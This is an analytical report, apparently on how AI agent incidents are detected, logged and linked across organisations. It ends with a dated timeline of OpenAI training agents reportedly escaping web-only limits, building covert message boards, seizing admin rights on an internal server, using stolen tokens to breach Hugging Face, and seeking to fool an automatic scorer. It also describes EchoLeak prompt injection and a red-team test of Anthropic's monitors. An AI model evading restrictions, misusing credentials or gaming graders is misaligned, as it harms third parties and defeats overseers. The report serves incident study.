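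Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, counted a result as a signal worth examining if there were at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what would be expected if the product made no difference. Model A easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 36. Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain and found 481 signals, of which 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably due to the patient's illness, and 17% needed more investigation. For AI agents, the equivalent of the patient's illness would be the job, since a model used mostly for bookkeeping handles more logins than one used to write poems.

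The ratio does not show how often model A misuses passwords. Suppose model A had run 12 million sessions and the other models 3 million in total. Model A would then have produced one report of password misuse per million sessions, and the others ten. Model A would look ten times safer by that measure, but its ratio would still be 6 because its users rarely report anything else.

The ratio can also change when the model's behavior doesn't. If annoyed users send in 600 more reports about model A's formatting, the share falls to 12 in 800 and the ratio to 1.5, too low to qualify. If a news story about another model brings in 300 more reports of password misuse, the comparison share rises from 1% to 10%, and model A's ratio drops to 0.6. This second effect is called masking, and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) warns that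 a low ratio doesn't rule out a problem. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) treats such methods as a first screen, after which someone has to read the individual cases. For AI agents, that would mean reading transcripts.

### One event seen from two sides

None of this arithmetic helps with the timber wholesaler's login and the software company's transcript. A pool containing both would have one report of a suspected password thief and one of a finished bookkeeping task, so no count would go up. If someone gave them the same label, they would be wrongly counted as two events instead of one.

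Joining the two requires record linkage, the same operation as finding duplicates. The simplest method requires an exact match, but it fails if, say, one company logs local time and the other doesn't. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the usual alternative to work from the 1940s to the 1960s, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter put into its standard form in 1969. For each clue, the analyst estimates how often it would agree if the two records described the same event, and how often it would agree by chance. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which agreement multiplies the odds of a match.

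The twenty companies ran a million sessions that month. If exactly one session was responsible for the wholesaler's login, the odds that it was any given session start at about one to a million. The figures below are invented.

| Clue | Agrees if it is the same event | Agrees by chance | Multiplies the odds by | Odds of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login in the same minute | 90% | 1 in 43,200 | 39,000 | 1 to 26 |
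| Same network address | 100% | 1 in 20 | 20 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Employee's username in the transcript | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 95,000 | 74,000 to 1 |

The time alone isn't enough to match two records, because about 23 unrelated sessions would fall in any given minute. The address adds little if a whole company's agents share it. The username is decisive because it is rare. Analysts normally accept pairs of records that score above one cutoff, reject those that score below a lower one, and have a person check the rest.

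Multiplying like this assumes that the clues are independent, and they often aren't. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how vaccination campaigns caused problems for the method in the World Health Organization's database. Many similar people got the same vaccine on the same dates, so unrelated reports looked like one case. A thousand agents that start the same job on the hour would probably cause the same confusion. Even with the paper's improved method, only 54% of the pairs of drug reports it flagged as duplicates were correct, and it found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set.

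If both companies' logs shared an identifier, most of this would be unnecessary. Without one, linkage depends on the same details that whoever runs the pool might remove to protect privacy. Analysts can still count reports that lack times, addresses or account names, but they can't match the wholesaler's login to anything. And a pool of incident reports wouldn't contain the software company's transcript, because the run looked like a success. Someone would have to search the records of ordinary, successful sessions to find it.

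## What logs and incident databases hold, and what they leave out

Anyone searching successful agent sessions for the timber wholesaler's login would be limited to what companies store about ordinary use. Under their current terms, leading developers and cloud providers often keep the text of a session for about a month, and which company holds it depends on how the customer bought the model. Public incident databases keep entries for years, but they include an event only if someone notices it and publishes it.

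### How long developers keep the text

Most deployers use a model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive text back. By default, OpenAI logs this traffic to check for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. For some features, including the one for running agents, it also stores task data until the customer deletes it.

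Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same 30-day limit for API text. Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years if automated systems flag a session as breaking its rules, and can keep the systems' scores for up to seven. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversation text by default, except for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days' retention. The two documents are compatible if the 30 days in the first is a maximum.

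Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the rule is stricter for these models because some kinds of misuse can be detected only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar point and extends it to agents that drift from what the user wanted, for example by continuing after someone has told them to stop. Both developers therefore accept part of the argument for pooling, at least for their own customers' traffic.

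Thirty days is a short time to keep transcripts when a behavior is rare. In the invented example of twenty companies, each received an average of 0.6 similar reports a month. When a company received its third report, the first would be 3.3 months old on average. All three would fall within the same 30 days only about one time in eight. The company could save each transcript as the report came in, but only if someone thought it might matter.

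### One model, several record holders

Cloud providers complicate this because they sell access to the same models under different terms. In Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic is the data processor for Claude, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. On Amazon Bedrock, the data processor is Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google offers both arrangements. Three businesses using the same version of Claude could therefore have their records held by three different companies.

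The terms have also changed quickly. In April 2026, AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* stated that AWS neither stored customers' text nor shared it with the models' developers. By June, AWS was requiring customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 to permit sharing with its developer, Anthropic. By October, AWS had dropped this requirement. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps the text from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and that its own staff review it where necessary, but Anthropic doesn't receive it.

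The table compares some of these arrangements. It leaves out exceptions for legal orders and safety investigations.

| How the deployer gets the model | Who keeps the text | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer; OpenAI sees the type and severity of any alert |
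| Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Anthropic, mainly through automated review |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic as data processor, at least 30 days | Anthropic, mainly through automated review |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS, but not Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer |

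These documents state what the companies permit themselves to do, which may differ from what they actually do. They also deal with customers' use, so they don't cover a developer's records of its own experiments, such as those behind the July 2026 incident.

### What the deployer keeps

The deployer can often keep the fullest record if it chooses to. When an agent operates a computer through Anthropic's tool, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's systems. The customer also controls the notes the agent saves with Anthropic's memory tool. In the bookkeeping example, the software company would therefore have the clearest evidence of the borrowed password, if it had stored the screenshots.

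Ready-made products keep logs for very different lengths of time. For some business customers, Anthropic stores transcripts of agent sessions run on employees' own machines for six years by default, but it doesn't capture sessions covered by a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI keeps the equivalent compliance logs for 30 days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to download them regularly. A small firm that hasn't set up these downloads may discover the limit only when it needs an older log.

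Deployers are also largely responsible for their own investigations. AWS handles incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and customers handle incidents in what they build on it. If the software company's agent logs in to the wrong place, AWS's service has still worked normally, so the company has to investigate.

### What an investigator would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out what information someone would need to explain an agent's behavior. They look for causes in how the developer built the system, in the circumstances of the run and in how the agent handled the task. For the bookkeeping agent, training might have rewarded finished work too strongly. The expired login and the old email containing a password were circumstances of the run. The agent might also have treated finding a password as permission to use it. These explanations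 call for different repairs, and knowing that a login took place doesn't show which of them is right.

To distinguish between such explanations, Ezell and colleagues would have investigators use three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, with everything that went into and came out of the model, including its chain of thought, plus times and identifiers;
- system documentation, including the exact model version and what changed in recent updates, and in serious cases access to the model so that investigators can rerun the event;
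- information about the agent's tools, such as how it got access to them and what state they were in before and after.

They recommend putting the less sensitive parts in the incident report and having companies keep the rest in case an investigator asks for it.

Ezell and colleagues tried this approach on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers found in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell's team couldn't tell from public accounts of the attack whether Copilot had failed to recognize the hidden text as an outsider's instructions, or had recognized it and complied anyway. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but without the logs an outsider can't easily judge whether the fix addresses the cause.

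Even with good records, a developer may not be able to determine what caused an incident. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to its own system but could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly.

The framework comes from reasoning about causes and from methods used in other industries. Ezell and colleagues didn't apply it to an incident with complete private records. The framework is useful for deciding which records to keep, but it can't show how often a missing record has prevented an investigation.

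The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so an investigator who relied on logs that a deployer keeps for 30 days would have to get them preserved almost immediately.

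### What 23 experts would record

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for attacks on AI agents. Two editors combined contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, including people at Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm. The experts are co-authors who wrote about their own specialties and don't necessarily endorse the rest. The paper is therefore a good source of problems that practitioners worry about, but it can't show how many agree on any one point.

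The proposed record would cover the whole run. Besides messages and reasoning, it would include what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools were available and which it used, and how much independence it was supposed to have and how much it actually had. It would also identify whose authority the agent was acting under at each step. For the bookkeeping agent, the record would show that it was working for the furniture shop but had logged in as an employee of the wholesaler.

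Logs may also be deleted too soon. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European Union rules that require companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, although the requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. In the invented example, six months would cover all three of a company's reports about seven times in eight. But the experts point out that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory gradually, so logs of the early steps may be gone by the time anyone recognizes the attack. They also don't know how much activity companies would need to log before and after an event.

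Even a complete log may be unreliable. Clocks on different machines can show different times. A compromised agent might alter its own logs, so the experts want records that nobody can change without leaving a trace. An attacker could also provoke an incident at a competitor, hoping that the resulting report would reveal the competitor's secrets.

One proposal for protecting privacy is to use reports with standard categories and no free text, where each category is broad enough to contain many cases. Analysts could count these reports but not link them, so investigators would still need the detailed records even if the public saw only the categories.

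### Why the records stay apart

Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer keeps no copy of the text. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these agreements to approved customers, many of which have obligations to protect the data they handle. OpenAI is introducing a system that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI receives the type and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share more. OpenAI could in principle compare alerts across customers, but only for problems that its automated checks detect. It can also withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer to investigate a severe risk. That helps with later events, but OpenAI would still lack the earlier text.

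*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed its data retention terms after businesses complained that they couldn't use its best models with sensitive information. The default for these models is still 30-day retention, but eligible customers can temporarily use Claude Fable with zero retention for internal work while Anthropic introduces a system that lets them hold the monitoring data themselves.

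Cloud arrangements create a different barrier, because the text exists but the developer can't read it. If a pattern of misuse is spread between Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, each company has only part of the text. Anthropic knows most about how it trained the model, but only AWS's reviewers can read what happened on Bedrock. Automated checks might still catch some of these events as they happen.

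Privacy law can prevent sharing even when everyone wants to share. The bookkeeping transcript would probably contain names, emails and a password. European law requires companies to collect and keep no more personal data than they need, but investigators usually can't know in advance which details they will need. Pustozerova and colleagues regard this trade-off as unresolved. Confidentiality agreements can also limit sharing, for example if the furniture shop has promised not to disclose its suppliers' prices.

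Trade secrecy affects information about the system more than information about the run. Explaining an incident may require details of the developer's training methods or the deployer's standing instructions to the agent, and these could help a competitor. Sharing only a redacted transcript would protect those details but might leave out the cause of the incident.

Fear of liability can stop a company from creating a record. Ezell and colleagues argue that companies don't know what legal risks they take on by documenting an incident, and that this discourages full reporting. This is plausible, but they don't measure how many reports go unwritten. The gaps left by retention limits, cloud boundaries and privacy law are structural in Vaughan's sense, whereas trade secrecy and fear of liability give companies a motive to withhold records. Legal protection might therefore persuade a reluctant company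 to pool its logs, but it can't restore logs deleted on schedule.

All of this becomes harder when agents from different organizations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organization controls all the agents, where several organizations share an environment with agreed rules, and where agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the first setting, the organization can order full logging. In the second, the shared rules could require compatible logs. On the open internet, nobody can require either, and some failures come from interactions that no single organization can control.

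Reid and colleagues based their framework on existing research and conversations with people in industry. It can help identify who can act, but it doesn't measure how often cross-organization failures happen. It mainly covers agents dealing with other agents, not visits to ordinary websites like the bookkeeping agent's. The wholesaler is in a similar position, though, because it hasn't agreed to any rules with the software company.

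### What reaches the news

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, was modeled on aviation safety databases. Volunteers and editors collect published reports, mostly from the news and trade press, and group those about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. It classified the incidents by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, then looked closely at those that drew an official response.

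They accept the criticism that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help another company avoid the same mistake. But after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, another researcher identified 24 sources of risk because public investigators had published detailed findings. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

The database's editors have tried to fill the gap by collecting responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found responses for 48 incidents, or 5% of the total, and for 5.8% of the incidents added since the effort began in 2023. Knowing who was responsible didn't seem to help much, since many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system drew little or no formal response.

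A lack of detail also makes different failures look alike. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one in which it braked unexpectedly and another in which it misidentified a stop sign. A database that recorded only the type of harm and a broad technical cause could group the two together, suggesting a pattern that might not exist.

Richards and colleagues can use the database to compare how companies and the public react to the incidents in it, but not to estimate how common those incidents are. They warn that the selection of incidents heavily affects the statistics. A few people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors have submitted only one. The database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but journalists are unlikely to cover an agent that tried an expired password and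 gave up.

### What people choose to disclose

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is based on a search of 17 kinds of sources, including news, security advisories, court records and research demonstrations. The search found 602 candidates, which the compilers reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. The records cover events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each has a supporting quotation, and a second person checked every record but could see the original labels. The compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

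The main analysis covers 336 records in which a system based on generative AI, which produces text or other content, took the action itself. In 81 of them (24%), someone suffered real harm. The registry's compilers warn against reading this share as the chance that an agent failure causes harm. Across all 487 records, how an event became public largely determines whether it counts as harmful.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
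|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor or announced by it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The share of records involving real harm will fall if researchers publish more demonstrations next year, even if agents cause as much damage as before. One independent researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, none of them involving real harm. Excluding that site raises that share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

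The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agents. In the main analysis, the harmful share is 8% for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. These figures can't establish that autonomy is dangerous, though it may well be, because the two groups contain different mixes of records. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 came from demonstrations or reported weaknesses. Of the 59 about fully autonomous agents, 33 came from attacks or failures in use, which are much more likely to have come to light because they caused harm.

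The registry also holds very few near misses. Only five of the 92 failures without an attacker did no real harm, and another 18 attacks or attempts in real use did no recorded harm. Even if all 23 were near misses, they would make up less than 5% of the catalog. Agents acting on their own probably have more harmless failures that never become public, such as a blocked login or a deletion that someone stopped in time. The registry's compilers note that people seldom report safeguards that worked.

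These missing cases would be especially useful for learning which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. The catalog also lacks a figure for total use, which is needed to calculate incident rates. Developers and cloud providers have some usage figures, but their logs have no labels for runs that went wrong without anyone noticing.

The registry is more reliable as a source of cases to test. Its compilers compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, so none covers the registry's 92 failures in which an agent caused trouble without an attacker. A developer can use that comparison to design better tests without knowing how often either problem occurs.

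### The 44 incidents that METR collected

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, studied AI agents used inside leading developers, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates these incidents by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide this. Because the ratings don't depend on damage, the collection can include events that harmed nobody, which news-based databases tend to miss.

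METR drew 18 of the incidents from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and received two anonymously from participating companies. Of the public ones, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are its published reports on its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. The collection doesn't show whether this is because Anthropic's models misbehave more often, because Anthropic looks harder or because it publishes more. METR had found more than 100 solutions in which models cheated, and it selected the 18 from its own tests because they were especially interesting.

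The collection is therefore good evidence that agents built by leading developers sometimes do these things, and that some try to conceal them. In 25 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. An AI model assigned the severity scores, and many public descriptions were too brief to interpret with much confidence.

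METR also found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the collection. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or not reported them.

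In a June progress report, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model and trying to defeat the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. An AI agent's closest equivalent to those notes is its chain of thought, which deployers and outside investigators usually can't see in full.

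## May to July 2026: what each party saw of OpenAI's agents

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training began leaving traces on other organizations' websites and on a server inside OpenAI. For two months, the people who found these traces explained each one without knowing about most of the others. Most accounts that connect the traces date from August and September, so it helps to separate what someone knew on a given day from what came out later.

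### The package flood at RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of code in the Ruby language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) counts more than 2,000 packages that agents submitted on May 11 and 12. RubyGems closed registration for new users on May 12 and reported a day later that the flood had stopped. It removed more than 500 packages and reopened registration on May 16.

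The maintainers first called it a "DDoS attack", an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* (2026). They also described it as spam from bot accounts. Maciej Mensfeld, of the RubyGems security team, thought the attackers were mostly targeting RubyGems itself. The Hacker News (2026) quoted him calling it a "major malicious attack" and reported that nobody knew who was behind it. Mensfeld also worried that the flood could be hiding something more sophisticated, though he said he had no proof.

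The security firm Socket examined the packages' contents. Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, named the episode and described more than 100 packages filled with pages from the websites of three London councils, mostly publicly available meeting calendars and agendas. Edwards offered four possible explanations: spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how easily someone could abuse a registry.

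The scraper explanation was close to right, but Edwards also thought a skilled human had written the code. Edwards took one detail as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship" and the use of three access keys as a plan to survive the loss of one. Kitts and colleagues think an AI model wrote the packages while doing web-lookup tasks. The agents apparently got RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages, to fetch the council pages for them. The councils' own logs would show visits from RubyDoc.info, so anyone who started there would have been two steps away from the agents.

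Some packages also contained code for stealing other users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems didn't yet know about. According to *RubyGems May Attack* (Adlam, 2026), RubyGems found no evidence that the thefts succeeded and fixed the flaw on July 9. Kitts and colleagues say the discovery of the flaw had nothing to do with the May packages. If so, nobody recognized for about two months that the removed packages contained evidence of an open security flaw.

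Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave "oai" as their author. This suggests a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have used those letters, and Adlam reports that RubyGems cannot establish from its own evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Kitts and colleagues also rely on similarities with agent activity on a German-language wiki. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), gives some further support. It cites people familiar with the matter, who say OpenAI's staff realized that their own AI was behind the flood only after Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. By that account, nobody knew in May what the packages were. Agents uploaded 5 more packages in late May and 83 on June 18, apparently without setting off another alarm.

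### Borrowed accounts at Hugging Face in May

On May 13, one of OpenAI's agents couldn't find a protein database file that its training task required. OpenAI says the agent guessed that Hugging Face might have the file and tried to get it with a user's access token (a kind of password for software) that somebody had already exposed online.

According to 凤凰网, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller later found that agents had also taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts that day and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers thought this looked like someone testing for a way in, but they found no evidence of a break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had disclosed the May 13 event in its August report and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Möller found.

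On May 26, agents in another run found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, then a small program there that relayed web traffic. So Hugging Face had records of OpenAI's agents on its site well before July. Much like the timber wholesaler in the bookkeeping example, it could see valid credentials in use. No public account shows that it noticed anything odd at the time, and a site with many users would have little reason to investigate a working token.

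### A wiki that almost nobody used

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that people had edited only about 20 times in the past decade. The researchers who investigated RubyGems found the posts together with Cormac Slade Byrd. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They had timed tasks that involved looking up answers on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way around this restriction and first posted on May 24.

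At first the agents saved lists of useful links. On June 16 the number of posts jumped, and the agents began to message each other directly, trading answers and ways to get around their restrictions. The wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages. On June 19 an agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

There is no record of what the administrator thought was happening, or of any report to anyone else. Deleting the pages was a sensible response to what must have looked like spam, but it could have destroyed the only outside record of what the agents were doing. Most of the text survived because the wiki's software keeps old versions of all but the shortest edits. Some of the other sites the agents used don't keep everything, and a few pages are permanently lost.

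Internet addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21. The next day the agents, which had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped posting almost completely. On June 26, 33 such addresses visited, accounting for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI. The researchers conclude that OpenAI discovered the message board and probably shut down the agents' activity.

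The timing makes this quite likely, but it is still inferred from website traffic. An address can't show who was reading or what they thought. The agents might also have stopped because their task happened to end the same week. If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI knew by June 21 that its agents were filling up a stranger's website. There is no sign that anyone told the administrator, and OpenAI's August report doesn't explicitly mention the wiki.

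### What OpenAI's own staff saw before July

Agents were also leaving messages inside OpenAI. The company ran a copy of Artifactory, made by the software firm JFrog, so that agents could install software packages without contacting the internet directly. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

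Around May 26, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI doesn't say how the team interpreted this or whom they told. Training continued, and on June 11 the company began training a new experimental model meant to be highly persistent, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

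The security alert of June 27 concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. The on-call responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a set of tests in which agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also worked out that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network, but they still advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

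OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasoning. The test probably influenced it, since anyone who asks agents to break into software expects to see signs of a break-in. The responders also apparently didn't know how far the agents had gotten. The agents had gained administrator rights over the package server the previous day.

If the wiki researchers are right, OpenAI staff were looking at one agent message board on June 26 and at a second, inside the company, on June 27. No public account shows that the two groups of staff shared what they found, or even knew about each other.

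### The outage and the report to JFrog

Late on July 4, the agents sent the package server so much traffic that it stopped working. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized repositories and programs that could run commands on the server. They recognized this as an administrator-level takeover. OpenAI took the server offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version on July 6.

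OpenAI also told JFrog that day about the Artifactory flaw the agents had used. As far as anyone has shown, this was the first time information about the agents' activity left OpenAI, and it took the form of a report about a weakness in a product. JFrog needed to know about the weakness, and other Artifactory customers presumably benefited. But OpenAI's account of the disclosure mentions only the vulnerability, and a vendor can fix a flaw without learning that a group of AI agents found it and used it for more than a week.

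It is unclear what OpenAI understood at this point. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company cleared the message board, repaired the flaw and believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's own report says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed, or how significant the agents' messages to each other were. These accounts could both be true. Technicians may have wiped the messages while rebuilding the server without treating them as important, or they may have understood the messages and not passed this on. Either way, the on-call staff had identified the board on June 27, and the people in charge of incidents still didn't know about it nine days later.

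This led the responders to make the wrong repair, because they treated the outage as a compromised server and fixed the server. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, and by that afternoon they had used a different method to build a new message board on the rebuilt server. The engineers who kept repairing the shuttle's O-rings had a similar experience, although their next problem took months to appear.

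### The break-in as Hugging Face saw it

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers July 9 to July 13. The agents first took control of a program run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it as a base. On July 11 they entered the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

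July 11 was a Saturday. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In its first announcement, Hugging Face had credited its detection to correlating such signals. Both statements can be true if the correlation came late. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It had a smaller version of OpenAI's problem, because the evidence of one event was spread across its own tools.

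Hugging Face had also been unable to read some of the evidence it held, because the agents had encrypted many of their instructions. Its staff could reconstruct what happened because, while fighting the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the program at Modal and matched them against Hugging Face's own. Without those logs, they would presumably have known much less about what the agents did before July 11.

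Modal had little to report. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal said that a customer's code had a weakness and that nobody had compromised its own platform. That fairly describes where the fault lay, and it also shows how a cloud provider can host part of an incident without having an incident of its own. OpenAI eventually identified four accounts on four outside services that its agents had used in the attack. One belonged to a customer of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents kept stolen credentials and other material from July 9.

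The two companies' records still don't match exactly. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) cites Hugging Face's report that agents ran their first command with full administrator rights on the outside system at 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI's table of events lists the first confirmed access of that kind to the program at Modal at 11:34. The companies may have recovered different logs, or they may define access slightly differently. Someone trying to match the events by time alone would have had trouble.

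The parties also disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI that include the agents' chain of thought. It found that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable given its logs, but a company that relied on that inference might have protected the wrong files.

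### Four days of not recognizing each other

Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16 and had already reported it to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents were responsible and thought they were running on software made for security research, which was a good guess. It thought the model might be a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open one without any. The agents actually came from a developer that was testing its own models, including one it had never released, with some safeguards switched off. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still reporting an attack of unknown origin.

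OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 (July 16 in Willison's timeline) as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Neither company realized that they each held a large part of the record of the same event.

Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity on the company's package server. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests that day. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems had triggered the alert, and OpenAI describes those attacks as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

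During the cleanup, responders found credentials belonging to Hugging Face in files they had saved from the account at Organization 1. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

The shared credentials, like the username in the wholesaler's case, were strong evidence of a connection but not quite proof, because two different intruders can steal the same credential. OpenAI says only that the match made a connection possible. The evidence became much stronger when Hugging Face then said that its own investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package server.

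Hugging Face may therefore have had OpenAI's name, or something close to it, in its files before the call. It isn't clear when its staff found the server's name or whether they recognized it. The two records were joined through a routine courtesy, when OpenAI's staff called to help a company whose passwords they had found. They didn't suspect that they were describing their own agents' work. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear at that point whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

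### The sequence by holder

The table covers the period up to that exchange on July 20. "None known" means no public account mentions an explanation or a report.

| Holder | What it saw | How it explained it then | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | A flood of packages, May 11–12 | A traffic attack, then spam | The public |
| Socket | More than 100 packages of council web pages | Four possibilities, none confirmed | The public |
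| Hugging Face, in May | Valid tokens in use; malformed files | None known | None known |
| Wiki administrator | Thousands of posts from May 24 | None known; deleted pages | None known |
| OpenAI, internal team | Message board and forbidden internet access, around May 26 | None known | None known |
| OpenAI, probable visitors to the wiki | Agents' posts, June 21 and 26 | None known | None known |
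| OpenAI, on-call responders | Port sweep and message board, June 27 | Activity from a test that could continue | None known outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, incident responders | Takeover of the package server, July 5 | A compromised server | JFrog, July 6 |
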